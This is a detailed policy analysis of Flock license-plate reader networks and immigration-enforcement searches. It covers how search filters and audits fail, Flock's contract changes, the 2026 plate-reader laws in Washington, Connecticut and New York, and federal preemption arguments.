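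Some customers fail to set up the filters they control. After activists found hundreds of immigration-related searches, officials in Shaker Heights, Ohio, admitted they had never turned the filter on. Dayton shut down its cameras after 7,100 such searches reached its network, and an internal investigation blamed staff for not setting up the city's safeguards properly. IRTF Cleveland's *Records show Cleveland’s Flock network used for immigration searches*, a repost of a cleveland.com report, describes both cases.

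The filter's main weakness is that an officer can avoid it by entering a different reason. Wyden cited records of 11.4 million searches in which more than 14 percent of the reasons consisted only of the word "investigation", with no case number. He also found that until August 18, 2025, agencies could require a case number, in which case their officers did not have to give a reason. If they gave none, the filter had no text to check. Flock removed the option shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it.

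Filters can also block searches that the law allows. The Missouri trooper who typed "immigration" after a stop with signs of human trafficking would now lose access to Illinois cameras, although Illinois law may well have permitted his search.

Flock says it does not store or log the queries it blocks. This is a serious flaw, because an Illinois administrator cannot find out whether a Texas officer tried an immigration search, got no Illinois results and tried again a minute later with "investigation" as the reason. That sequence would be far better evidence of a hidden purpose than any vague entry alone.

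### Looking for a test of the filters

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the filters. In 2026 Flock hired Bishop Fox, a security firm, to review its products, but Langley described the review as a data security measure and did not say it covered the filters. The available evidence comes from logs in which immigration searches appeared after someone had switched on a filter.

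Cleveland's log is the most detailed. The city says it turned on the immigration filter on November 17, 2025. Between December 28 and January 27, its log recorded 163 searches with "immigration" in the reason, 55 of them marked as civil. News 5 Cleveland counted 168 that mentioned immigration or ICE. The city attributed these searches to drones that Flock had mistakenly connected to the national network for a few days, and said the filter had protected the plate readers throughout. Signal Cleveland reports that Flock said no images were shared.

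This explanation is possible, but a comparison with Twin Falls gives reason to doubt it. Twin Falls, which was also open to national searches, logged 631 immigration-related searches over three months of 2026, or about seven a day. At that rate, Cleveland's 163 would have taken more than three weeks. The comparison isn't conclusive, because immigration searches may have been more frequent in January. The dates in the log could settle the question, since if the explanation is right, all the searches should fall within the few days when the drones were connected.

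The log from Lynnwood, Washington, is weaker evidence. It covers July to mid-August 2025 and contains immigration-related searches. Wyden's account implies that Flock had enabled the filters in Washington by July 25, but the searches may all have come before then. In Illinois, a federal analyst's searches with "ICE" in the query field reached the state's data, though their date is also uncertain.

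The filter would be easy to test directly. A police officer in an unfiltered state could search for a test vehicle several times, entering prohibited reasons for some searches and allowed reasons for others, while a department in a filtered state checked which searches it received. This would show whether the filter catches the intended words, including abbreviations such as "ERO".

It would not show how many officers avoid those words. To find that out, an investigator would compare logs from filtered and unfiltered networks and look for the same plate under two different reasons. Outsiders can rarely do this because Flock masks the plates in those logs. Flock could, because an immigration search blocked in Illinois would still appear in the logs of the unfiltered networks it reached.

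### Offense types, case codes and audits

The mandatory list of offense types, introduced in December 2025, makes the logs easier to read but does little to verify an officer's purpose. The ACLU objects that the menu just gives officers acceptable answers to choose from. Some of the options are also vague. Cleveland's network received close to a million searches a month, and tens of thousands gave little detail, with entries such as "other-investigation" and "other-other".

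In August 2026, Flock announced offense filtering for sharing, which makes better use of the menu. A city can list the offenses for which another agency may search its cameras. In an example from Langley, one city lets another search for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime but not for immigration enforcement. The older filter blocks only searches that contain certain words, so a search labeled "investigation" is allowed. The new one can block any search for an offense that the city has not approved, including "other".

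The ACLU is right that an officer can get past this filter too, by falsely choosing "stolen vehicle". But an auditor could check that specific claim against a case file more easily than "investigation". Flock will require case codes by the end of 2026, which should make the file easier to find. Officers will be able to skip the code in an emergency, though Flock will flag those searches for review. The camera's owner will still depend on the other agency to open its files.

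Flock has also expanded its own checks on searches. In 2025 its chief communications officer told the press that it was "not Flock's job to police the police", a remark Wyden quoted when criticizing the company. Flock's Audit Assistance now flags abnormal searches to an agency's administrator. By August 2026 more than a third of customers had adopted it, and Flock will make it compulsory for police by the end of the year. Flock will also automatically suspend some users until an administrator has reviewed their searches.

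Langley says such reviews have been associated with the arrests of several officers. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. Immigration searches pose another problem because the administrator who reviews the alert works for the agency that ran the search. For example, a supervisor at Florida's wildlife commission has no reason to stop an officer from doing work the governor assigned.

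The camera's owner, who has a reason to object, now receives less information. In December 2025 Colwell told customers that network audits would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description or the free-text reason for the search. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) quotes his email, which said the change was meant to protect investigations and officers. Withholding names and plates can be defended on those grounds, but it is much harder to see how the typed reasons, which exposed the searches in Danville's log, endanger an officer.

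Colwell also recommended that customers consider switching from nationwide to statewide lookup until new redaction tools were ready, according to *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (van Pelt, 2025). Flock gave this advice because the public was reading the logs, but it would have been equally good advice for a department worried about searches for ICE.

### Ownership and control in the contracts

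Flock Safety's 2025 standard terms define a permitted purpose as any legitimate public-safety or business purpose "to the extent permitted by law". They do not specify which state's law applies when a Texas officer searches an Illinois camera.

Flock's new standard terms in February 2026 made the customer's ownership of the data explicit but, according to Stanley, also gave Flock the sole right to decide how, when and in what form customers can access it. He added that Flock had dropped a sentence promising not to sell the data and had given itself a perpetual right to use it to improve its services.

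Flock Safety's *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026) responds that the promise not to sell was redundant and that perpetual licenses are normal in the software industry. It says Flock may disclose data only for operational needs, such as cloud hosting, or to third parties at the customer's direction. If Flock keeps to that, the new terms did not make it easier for ICE to get plate data. But they weaken the claim that customers control the data, since Flock decides how customers can access their own data.

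Van Pelt reports that on December 19, 2025 Flock added a contract term requiring customers, as far as the law allows, to cover its losses from claims over their sharing of data. The term would be fair if an administrator had knowingly opened a city's cameras to other states. In a case like Mountain View's, the city would argue that the sharing was Flock's, and the dispute over who switched on the setting would also be about who pays.

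*Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) describes contract terms from August 2026 that give Flock's customers more protection. Sharing a customer's data without permission is on its face a breach of contract, which entitles the customer to legal remedies. Flock also gave up its right to disclose confidential data to a government agency in an emergency without asking the customer. It may now suspend users it reasonably suspects of breaking its rules on access and use, without first establishing a violation.

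These terms would help a city if Flock had enabled sharing without its permission, but they would do little for a city that had joined national lookup, because its own administrator had authorized the searches. They apply only to customers whose agreements refer to Flock's online terms, not to those with separately negotiated contracts.

### Connecticut's clause

In March 2026, CT Mirror (2026) reported that a bill before the Connecticut legislature would bar police from contracting with any vendor that did not accept the bill's limits on sharing plate data. The governor signed the bill on May 4, which brought the requirement into force for new and renewed contracts, and Flock changed its Connecticut terms. The new terms prohibit Flock from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, according to *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026).

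A clause like this gives a town its own claim against Flock if the company repeats something like the CBP pilot. More often, another police department runs the search and passes on the result. The clause is less useful in those cases because that department is not a party to the town's contract.

Flock has therefore also changed its software to limit sharing to agencies in Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island, and has set up a process for collecting their written promises to follow Connecticut law, according to Flock Safety's *What Does Connecticut SB397 Mean for ALPR Use Across the State?* (2026). The geographical limit should block searches by a deputy in Texas, but the promises have the same weakness as the declarations that Illinois requires.

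Towns with older contracts do not get the new clause until they renew. According to Chen (2026), an analyst for the state legislature, they can rely in the meantime on the statute, which has restricted vendors under contract with public agencies since October 1, 2026.

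## Changes to state law enacted and proposed since the searches came to light

The vendor clause was part of a broader Connecticut law on plate readers, which the legislature passed after reports of immigration searches of local cameras. Washington had passed a law for the same reason in March 2026. New York's law, signed in May, restricts cooperation with ICE in general and does not mention plate data.

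### What Washington's police may search for

Washington Governor Bob Ferguson signed Senate Bill 6002, the Driver Privacy Act, on March 30, 2026, and it took effect that day. The votes were 39–10 in the Senate and 84–10 in the House. *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (Goldstein-Street, 2026) describes the law as a response to the University of Washington study of Border Patrol access.

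The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) bars state and local agencies from using plate readers or their data except for listed purposes. Police may look for vehicles that are stolen, associated with a missing or endangered person, connected with a felony or gross misdemeanor, or owned by someone with an outstanding warrant for such a crime. They may also compare plates with certain government databases. Other agencies may use the cameras to enforce parking rules, study traffic and run truck weigh stations.

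A civil immigration case fits none of the purposes for which the act lets police use plate readers. Overstaying a visa is not a crime, and an administrative warrant from ICE is not a felony warrant. The act also expressly forbids agencies to use plate readers for "immigration investigation or enforcement", for investigating protected health care, or for monitoring activity that the state constitution and the First Amendment protect.

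The immigration ban is less clear about federal crimes such as returning after deportation, which can be a felony. The ban applies "in accordance with" the Keep Washington Working Act, which limits giving out personal information only in noncriminal matters. A department could argue that it was investigating a felony and that the ban therefore did not apply.

### Who may have Washington's data

Even under that argument, the department could not give ICE the result. An agency may not "disclose, share, or permit access to" plate data "except as required in a judicial proceeding". It may give direct access to its system only to other state or local agencies that the act authorizes to collect plate data, and to its vendor only as far as the vendor's work requires.

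Under a literal reading of these two rules, police in Renton could let police in Kent search their cameras but could not email Kent a single photograph. A court would probably treat the permission for direct access as an exception to the general ban, but the legislature could have made this clear.

Washington's act defines an agency as including "all state agencies and all local agencies", without specifying that they must be in Washington. El Cajon bases its defense in California on similar wording. The argument is much weaker in Washington, because the act requires every agency that uses a plate reader to register it with the state's attorney general, and a law with that requirement is very unlikely to authorize a sheriff in Texas.

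Washington's sharing rule covers far more than immigration cases. A Washington officer may search for a car in a robbery case that Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is investigating, but may not give HSI the result unless a judicial proceeding requires it. The same limit affects detectives in Portland, Oregon, when a suspect drives across the river into Washington. Washington police can also no longer get national lookup in exchange for opening their cameras to other states.

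Police also need a warrant to get plate data from private owners, so a homeowners' association with Flock cameras can no longer share its records with the local department without one.

Vendors must build in technical controls to prevent access by unauthorized agencies, including access for federal civil immigration enforcement, and set every sharing option to off by default. They also may not change the system, including through software updates that may alter sharing permissions, "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. Flock's pilot with the Border Patrol would have broken these rules, and so would turning on a national setting without telling the city, as Mountain View accuses Flock of doing. The word "or" weakens the rule on system changes, because a vendor might claim that an email announcing a change gave the agency knowledge of it.

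### Where cameras may not record

Agencies may not collect plate data at schools, places of worship, courts, food banks, or places that provide protected health care or handle immigration matters. The ban also covers each site's "immediate surroundings" and the access to and from it.

It is unclear how far the rule extends, because the act defines these facilities as only the buildings and any adjacent parking lots that mainly serve them. A camera aimed at a church's driveway is plainly illegal, but one at the next intersection may be legal even though it would record many of the same cars. The rule also creates a practical problem for patrol cars with plate readers, which pass schools and churches all day.

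To stop a vehicle after a match, an officer must either have independent grounds for suspicion or check the plate by eye and confirm by other means that it is in a permitted database.

### The 21-day limit

Agencies must delete most plate data within 21 days. They may keep records longer as evidence of specific offenses, or under a warrant or court order. The act defines a "subpoena" as a court order, so a subpoena that ICE issues without a judge does not qualify. Agencies may keep data for traffic studies for 30 days and data from weigh stations for six months.

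The Washington chapter of the American Civil Liberties Union had led the campaign for a law but disliked the result. The original bill allowed data to be kept for 72 hours and limited criminal searches to felonies. Goldstein-Street quotes Tee Sannon, the chapter's technology policy director, who called the final bill's longer period "unacceptable" and said that the bill gave people's privacy no "meaningful protections". The sponsor, Senator Yasmin Trudeau, called it "the strongest bill in the country" but also a minimum that later legislatures could build on.

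Sannon's objection is strongest as a general point about privacy. Three weeks of records can reveal where someone works, worships and sleeps. Adding gross misdemeanors was also a large expansion, because the category includes shoplifting and drunk driving.

A shorter retention period would have done little to stop the immigration searches, so the limits on who may search are more important for that purpose. The Yakima County searches for ICE, for example, covered little more than the previous day. An officer who wants to find a car today needs recent records, and a 72-hour limit would leave those in place.

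Police argue that they often don't know which records they will need. At a New York Assembly hearing in November 2026, law enforcement officials said plate data could be invaluable in cases such as carjackings (Campbell (2026), in *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit on police retaining Flock*). Connecticut's police chiefs defended the cameras as an important crime-fighting tool in August 2026, amid calls for a pause (Dunavin (2026), in *CT police chiefs defend license plate cameras amid public outcry*).

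These are good reasons to have the cameras, but they do not show how long police need the data. That would require a count of how many solved cases depended on records that were 3, 10 or 20 days old. Washington agencies must soon publish annual figures on arrests, prosecutions and recovered cars, but the act does not require them to report the age of the records they used. Flock has cut its default retention period for new customers to seven days, which suggests that the company thinks many departments can manage with less than 21.

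### Registration and audits

Each agency had 180 days, until September 26, 2026, to register its system with the attorney general. The agency's head must certify that the system complies with the act, that a policy governs its use and that officers receive training. An agency may not use an unregistered system. Registration should give the state a complete list of the agencies with plate readers.

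The agencies must record who ran each search, when, on which cameras and for what specific purpose. They must also record any associated case number and, in criminal investigations, the offense type. They must keep these records for two years and audit them at least once a year. They may not use the plates and other search terms in the logs to investigate anyone.

Each department conducts these audits itself. The attorney general's model policies are not due until July 2027, and agencies have until December 2027 to adopt policies and file their first annual reports. Those reports must name every other government body that received or accessed plate data and give the number of times this happened. Readers could compare the reports with the search logs if the logs remain public.

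### Whether the public can still read the logs

The act exempts plate data from Washington's public-records law, which could otherwise have given anyone another way to get the data. Local officials had feared that stalkers could request it to follow someone, and according to Goldstein-Street, this had led some to pull back on using the cameras.

The exemption probably doesn't cover the kind of records that exposed the Border Patrol's searches. *Closing the Blinds*, an analysis by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises Washington's local governments, explains that the exemption covers information the cameras collect about vehicles. The act separately defines records of who used the system, and how and when, as "audit trail data". Agencies must partly redact plates and other unique identifiers before releasing those records, but the name of the searching agency and the stated purpose of the search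 should stay visible.

The act makes these logs easier to get in one respect, because agencies must now download their vendor's audit records and keep them. In 2025, five Washington police departments withheld their network audits on the grounds that their staff had never reviewed them. Flock has decided to drop officers' typed reasons from network audits, and without those reasons a log may not show the "specific purpose" that the act requires.

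The main danger is that records officers will redact too much. Anyone who willfully releases plate data in violation of the act commits a crime, and MRSC warns that this penalty may override the usual protection for officials who disclose records in good faith. MRSC also thinks the exemption applies to requests already pending when the governor signed the bill.

If a Washington department joined a forbidden network today, an outsider would have a fair chance of discovering it. Virginia's legislature, by contrast, exempted the search logs themselves from public disclosure.

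### Penalties in Washington

Anyone who "willfully and intentionally" searches plate data for an unauthorized purpose, or shares it or permits access in violation of the act, commits a gross misdemeanor. A detective who knowingly lends a login to a federal agent could be prosecuted, as could an administrator who deliberately gives the Border Patrol access. An administrator who misunderstood a setting would be harder to prosecute.

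A person injured by a violation can sue for damages, a court order or both, and may recover legal fees. Unlike California's law, the act does not require proof that the defendant acted knowingly, but it sets no minimum award. It also leaves courts to decide what counts as an injury, the question that has divided California's appeal judges.

A violation by a vendor under contract with a public agency also counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general can therefore sue Flock without showing that it was an accomplice of a police department. In Illinois, by contrast, Secretary of State Giannoulias accused Flock of breaking state law but had no clear power to penalize it.

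State courts must exclude information that someone obtained by knowingly breaking the rules on its use. This requirement does not bind immigration judges, who work for the federal government.

### New York's Local Cops, Local Crimes Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in May 2026 as part of the state budget. It mainly targets the 287(g) program. The New York Executive Law bars local governments and police from entering or remaining in a 287(g) agreement, including "any formal or informal agreement" under which an officer may engage in or assist immigration enforcement.

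News reports and advocates usually give August 25, 2026 as the day the act took effect, but the statute attaches that date only to the subdivision that voids existing agreements. *Budget Legislation Affecting Interactions with Immigration Enforcement*, a bulletin for New York's police chiefs, says that the ban and most other provisions were already in effect before June 25. If the bulletin is right, the ban on informal agreements already applied to the searches labeled "ICE" and "Wanted by ICE" that New York officers were still running in July.

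It is still unclear whether those searches were illegal. S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF describe the act as a ban on both formal and informal cooperation with ICE, but its text bans agreements. If a department runs plates whenever an ICE officer calls, a court could reasonably find an informal agreement. An officer who runs a plate once as a favor has a better defense. The act also defines immigration enforcement as the enforcement of civil law, so a search for someone ICE wanted on a criminal charge would be lawful.

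Another part of the package seems much better suited to plate data. The New York State Senate's *Restriction on use of municipal government resources for immigration enforcement* (2026) bars municipal employees from using public resources for immigration enforcement or giving immigration authorities personal information, such as addresses. The New York State Senate's *Restrictions on immigration enforcement by state employees* (2026) places the same limits on state employees.

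But neither rule covers the people who run plate searches. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) excludes police officers, peace officers and civilian employees of state law enforcement agencies who collect, analyze or share evidence or intelligence. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Municipal Law Section 996* (2026) shows a similar exclusion in the local rule. A detective may therefore look up where a resident's car was last night without breaking the local rule, even though a town clerk may not give ICE that resident's address. State troopers probably remain bound by Governor Cuomo's 2017 executive order, since the act allows stricter state policies.

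The act requires the attorney general to publish guidance on limiting access to government databases for immigration enforcement. Those include databases that private vendors maintain, so the guidance should cover Flock's. It is due by January 1, 2027, but local governments are not required to adopt it.

### Who enforces the New York act

The package created an Office of Immigrant Trust under the attorney general, Letitia James. According to the New York State Senate's *Office of immigrant trust* (2026), it can take complaints from the public, issue subpoenas, examine agency records and question witnesses under oath. It can also ask a court to stop a violation or seek a period of monitoring. The statute does not provide for fines or for damages to the person whose car police tracked.

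The office can investigate local police on its own authority, but it needs a referral from the governor to investigate agencies under the governor, including the State Police. An inquiry into the State Police search of March 2025 would therefore depend on the governor's consent.

James and Hochul announced in July that they had notified 12 agencies with 287(g) agreements of the new rules. By August 25, James's office had subpoenaed five agencies that had not confirmed plans to end their agreements or had given unsatisfactory answers. The five included the Nassau County police and sheriff, according to *Nassau Police, Sheriff Subpoenaed Over ICE Agreements as State Ban Takes Effect*. Nassau's police were also among the four departments whose plate searches named immigration or ICE.

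The subpoenas concerned agreements, which are written down and easier to prove than searches. S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF point out that the office can hold officers accountable only for searches it can see, and New York does not require police to record why they search. The office's power to examine records would help once it had a reason to suspect a department, but it has no obvious place to start when a log repeatedly lists "investigation" as the reason for a search.

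As of December 1, 2026, New York still had no statute on plate readers, only proposed statewide limits (*Police use of AI in New York* (2026)). Hughes (2026), in *NYS lawmakers look to regulate Flock automated license plate readers*, reported in November that the state had no minimum standards for collecting, keeping or using the data. The New York Civil Liberties Union's *Demand ALPR Guardrails in New York* supports a bill on the issue (A.10808 in the Assembly and S.9890 in the Senate). The group wants tighter limits on use, much shorter retention and a ban on sharing outside New York without a judge's warrant. Civil-liberties groups told the Assembly that police should delete the data within 48 hours.

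### Connecticut's list of recipients

Connecticut's law began with reporting by the news site CT Insider, which found that outside agencies had searched local police data thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE" and "ICE-assist". Napack reports in *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement* that three legislative committees then proposed three different bills. One would have let agencies keep plate data for 30 days and required a warrant in some cases to access it after seven, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026). The final law set the limit at 21 days, with exceptions for evidence and several administrative uses.

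Legislators put the plate-reader rules into a broader bill that also allowed people to sue federal immigration agents, and no Republican voted for it. Some Republicans worried that the limits would make it harder to catch violent criminals who cross state lines. David Rutigliano, a Republican representative, said he was "torn" because local police had recovered many stolen cars with the cameras.

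Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has limited both the purposes for which police may search license-plate data and who may receive it. Police may search for people with outstanding warrants, missing or endangered people, and stolen vehicles, or as part of a specific criminal investigation with reasonable suspicion of an offense. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-14* (2026) also bars agencies from using the data to assist in "any civil or criminal immigration enforcement activity". This ban is clearer than Washington's because it expressly includes the federal crime of returning after deportation.

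Connecticut's agencies may share license-plate data with one another and with police forces in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island that promise in writing to follow Connecticut's limits. A task force with a Connecticut member can also get data for a specific investigation. Every other police force, including federal agencies, needs a probable-cause warrant from a judge, unless it is checking a possible match in the federal terrorist database.

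The choice of states appears to depend more on geography than on law. Vermont is one of the states where Flock believes the law requires an immigration filter, but its police need a warrant to get Connecticut's data. New York has no plate-reader statute, and officers there have logged searches for ICE, yet its police need only sign a declaration. If an officer in Nassau County, just across Long Island Sound from Connecticut, violates the declaration and types "investigation" as the reason for a search, nobody in Connecticut is likely to notice.

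Connecticut responds better than Illinois when an outside agency breaks its declaration. Chen (2026) explains in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* that a department that suspects an outside agency of misusing the department's data must notify the state's Police Officer Standards and Training Council. If the council agrees, it must direct every police agency in Connecticut to stop sharing with that agency. The threat of losing access to camera data from the whole state may matter more to a New York police chief than a small fine would.

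### Connecticut's limit on automatic access

Connecticut's most unusual rule bars an agency from giving another public agency "real-time, bulk or automatic access" to its plate data except in response to a documented, case-specific request. This affects how lookups work, because an ordinary lookup returns any match automatically.

A strict reading of the rule could stop Connecticut departments from using a shared search network even among themselves. Police would probably argue that an officer who enters a reason and case number has made a documented, case-specific request. If courts accept that, the rule would require little beyond what Flock's search form already does. If they require someone to read and approve each request, the rule would change the system more than any other provision in the three laws.

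The act's definition of a public agency covers Connecticut's own state and local bodies, so a New York department that has signed the declaration could argue that the rule on automatic access does not apply to it. That would leave an outside agency freer than the police in the next Connecticut town, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

Soon after passing the act, the legislature repealed one of its strict rules, according to Chen. The rule had required contracts to forbid vendors from storing one agency's plate data together with another's. Keeping every town's records apart could have made a shared network much harder to run.

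### Remedies and records in Connecticut

The attorney general can sue a vendor that sells plate data or shares it without permission, and a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. Any damages go to the person harmed. Individuals can also sue an agency for a court order or a ruling that it broke the law, but not for damages.

The training council can suspend or revoke an officer's certification for misusing the data knowingly and "with malicious intent". This standard suits an officer who uses the data to stalk a former girlfriend, but it is a poor fit for one who runs a plate for ICE because he thinks he is helping a fellow officer. The act does not make either search a crime.

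Connecticut Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff wanted to exempt plate data from public-records requests, for much the same reason as Washington's local officials. The state's Freedom of Information Commission and public-records advocates objected. Under the compromise, plate data is confidential, but usage logs and most camera locations are public once agencies have removed any plate data, so a study like the one in Washington should be possible in Connecticut.

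The training council must also write a model policy. *Police standards council recommends new rules on Flock cameras* (Pazniokas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the council recommended stringent new rules for a wide range of surveillance technology.

### California's veto and other proposals

California's legislature tried to tighten its older law before Washington or Connecticut acted. In 2025 it passed SB 274, which would have required police to delete most plate data after 60 days and the state Department of Justice to audit agencies at random. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that fall, arguing that it did not properly balance privacy with public safety. He said that in cold cases, for example, investigators may not know until after 60 days that they need the data.

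Data can become useful after 60 days, a year or ten years, so the argument applies equally to any time limit. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union answered this kind of argument at the Assembly hearing, calling the practice of keeping data in case it becomes useful "precisely the logic of mass surveillance". Washington and Connecticut have since chosen a limit about a third as long as California's would have been, with exceptions for evidence in known cases.

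The loss of the audits probably mattered more for immigration searches, because California has no regular way to find departments that break its sharing ban. Random audits could have included the cities that residents and reporters later investigated.

In Illinois, the bill to allow lawsuits over plate-reader violations was still in committee in September 2026. The Virginia State Crime Commission had recommended fines and loss of certification to the legislature, but these were not law. Arizona's attorney general has undertaken a review, and Ohio's has called for a law to make misuse a crime. Such a law could let Ohio prosecute its officers for misusing another state's cameras, which the state with the cameras usually cannot do. It would not cover searches on behalf of ICE if Ohio considered them legitimate police work.

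### Which routes the new laws close

Washington and Connecticut no longer let a department give the Border Patrol standing access by name to its license-plate data. Connecticut allows federal agencies to get specific data with a judge's warrant or for a terrorist-database match, and Washington allows disclosure when a judicial proceeding requires it. New York has no such rule, so a department there could still approve the Border Patrol's request in Flock's software, unless doing so was part of an agreement to help with civil enforcement.

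Washington and Connecticut also no longer let their agencies take part in national lookup in its ordinary form. Washington agencies cannot open their systems to police elsewhere. Connecticut agencies cannot join a network unless every participant signs a declaration, and even then most out-of-state police need a warrant. New York's cameras can remain in national lookup, so a deputy in Florida can still search them for ICE if the department that owns them allows it.

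All three laws restrict local officers from searching on ICE's behalf, but this restriction is the hardest to enforce. Washington and Connecticut ban the search itself. New York bans 287(g) agreements and probably any standing informal arrangement, but perhaps not a single search done as a favor. Officers can still enter false reasons for their searches. Washington's required case numbers make false reasons easier to catch, and Connecticut requires officers to record any associated case number in criminal investigations.

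In Washington, a federal agent who borrows a detective's login would break the access rules, and the detective could be prosecuted for knowingly lending it. Connecticut bars the sharing but has no criminal penalty, and New York's act has no rule on logins.

The route through ICE's own hotlist gets the least attention. Washington's list of permitted databases omits the FBI's Immigration Violator file, and the state's immigration ban should keep police from using it. Connecticut lets police compare plates with the whole National Crime Information Center database, which contains that file. The state's ban on assisting immigration enforcement should still make it illegal to act on ICE's entries, but an administrator who reads only the list of databases could easily miss this. New York's act does not forbid departments from turning the file on.

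| | Washington, SB 6002 | Connecticut, Public Act 26-14 | New York, Local Cops, Local Crimes Act and related provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | March 30, 2026 | October 1, 2026; vendor contract terms from May | Mostly by June 2026; existing 287(g) agreements void from August 25 |
| Recipients | Authorized Washington agencies; others only as a judicial proceeding requires | Connecticut agencies; police in three nearby states and some task forces with a declaration; most others with a warrant | No specific limit on plate data |
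| Purposes | Listed uses only; no immigration use | Listed uses only; no civil or criminal immigration use | No agreements to assist civil immigration enforcement; other limits exclude police |
| Retention | 21 days, with exceptions | 21 days, with exceptions | No limit |
| Audits and records | Search records kept two years; yearly internal audit; public annual report | Reason and any case number recorded for criminal investigations; usage reports; logs public after redaction | No plate-reader audits; optional database guidance due by January 1, 2027 |
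| Remedies | Criminal penalty; private suits, including for damages; consumer-protection claims against vendors; exclusion of evidence | Attorney general suits and civil penalties against vendors; private suits for court orders; officer discipline | Attorney general suits for court orders, and monitoring; governor's referral needed for state agencies |

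## Whether federal law overrides the state restrictions

All of these laws depend on a state's power to forbid its police to give plate data to federal immigration agents, a power the Trump administration disputes. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The administration has sued Illinois, New York, Minnesota and several cities, arguing that their limits on helping ICE conflict with federal immigration law.

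The federal government has lost nearly all of these cases so far. But no court appears to have ruled on whether federal immigration law overrides a state's limits on plate data. The El Cajon case depends on a California statute. Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit* describes a federal appeal over the Illinois State Police's cameras, but that appeal concerns alleged unconstitutional searches, not data sharing. Any answer for plate data is therefore an inference from cases about jails, driver's records and police cooperation in general.

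### The ban on commandeering state officers

The states' main defense is the anti-commandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court bases on the Tenth Amendment and the structure of the Constitution. Under this doctrine, Congress can have federal officers carry out a federal program, but it cannot force state or local officers to do so. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court therefore struck down a federal requirement that local police run background checks on handgun buyers.

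*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) applied the rule to legislatures. Congress had barred states from authorizing sports betting. The ban did not require any state officer to act, but the Court struck it down because Congress was still giving orders to state legislatures. *Brief of New Jersey, the District of Columbia* (2026), which New Jersey and other states filed in a New York case, stresses two reasons for the doctrine: voters should know which government to blame for a policy, and Congress should not shift the cost of its programs to the states. Both reasons apply to plate readers, because residents may well blame the town if ICE uses its cameras to find someone, and the town pays for the cameras.

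*Murphy* matters here because the administration wants courts to remove the bans so that willing officers can help, and denies that it wants to force local police to do anything. Whoever ran the Yakima County searches for ICE in May 2025 was presumably willing. A federal judge in New York City rejected the administration's argument on October 15, 2026, calling it "a backdoor around the Tenth Amendment" (quoted in Somin 2026, *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case*). The judge reasoned that without its bans, the city could not stop its employees from spending its resources on immigration enforcement. The same reasoning should protect a ban on plate searches, because an officer who runs a search for ICE uses the department's login and paid time.

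*Printz* left open whether Congress may require states simply to report information. The federal government could argue that handing over a plate record is more like filing a report than running a background check. But Congress would first have to pass such a requirement, and no federal statute appears to require police to give plate data to ICE.

### Is a car's location "immigration status"?

The closest thing to a federal ban on these state laws is section 1373 of title 8 of the US Code, *Communication between government agencies and the Immigration and Naturalization Service*. Under this 1996 law, state and local governments may not stop their officials from giving immigration authorities information "regarding the citizenship or immigration status" of a person.

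A plate record shows a car, a place and a time, but not whether the driver is a citizen. The government could bring it within section 1373 only by reading "regarding" broadly enough to cover information that merely helps ICE find someone. The Justice Department took a similarly broad view of the section when it sued New York over driver's records.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected a broad reading of section 1373 in *United States v. California* (2019). The case involved California's non-cooperation law, SB 54, which lets police share a person's immigration status but restricts the sharing of jail release dates and home addresses. The court held that immigration status is "naturally understood as a reference to a person's legal classification under federal law". The trial court had also found that section 1373 does not cover "release dates and addresses",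 in a passage quoted in CaseBriefsCo's *United States v. California*.

A home address is usually more useful for finding someone than one sighting of a car, so if section 1373 does not cover the address, it is hard to see how it could cover the sighting. This is an inference, but a strong one. The Ninth Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts in California and Washington.

Section 1373 also probably cannot override any state law. Under *Murphy*, a federal statute can override state law only if it regulates private parties, and section 1373 addresses only governments. The Third Circuit relied on that point in a 2021 case from New Jersey. Homer (2026), in *Immigration Enforcement and Constraints on Information Commandeering*, argues that the section violates the anti-commandeering doctrine outright.

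The Center for Immigration Studies, which favors tighter immigration limits, makes the best counterargument in *Is Federal Anti-Sanctuary Law Constitutional?* In 2000 the Supreme Court upheld a federal privacy law on drivers' records because it regulated states "as the owners of data bases". The group argues that section 1373 does the same. But the privacy law also restricted private companies that resold the records, and *Murphy* treated the 2000 decision as one about laws that apply to states and private parties alike. Congress could try to use that exception. States would find it harder to resist a law that required everyone with plate data, including companies that track cars for repossession, to answer ICE's requests.

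New York and Connecticut have more reason to worry about section 1373 because both are in the Second Circuit. That court rejected a Tenth Amendment challenge to the section in 1999, and in 2020 it let the federal government require compliance as a condition of a grant. New Jersey and other states argue that *Murphy* effectively overruled the first decision, and that the second does not apply because a state can turn down a grant. Until the court agrees, New York and Connecticut are safer arguing that a car's location is not immigration status.

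### The suits against Illinois and New York

The Illinois case tests the TRUST Act, which probably prohibited CBP's access to Flock cameras in the state. Federal trial judge Lindsay Jenkins dismissed the administration's suit on July 25, 2025. She held that federal law allows states to help with immigration enforcement but does not require it, according to Reason (2025). Law & Crime quotes her conclusion that the state and local policies do not make ICE's job harder but "just don't make it easier."

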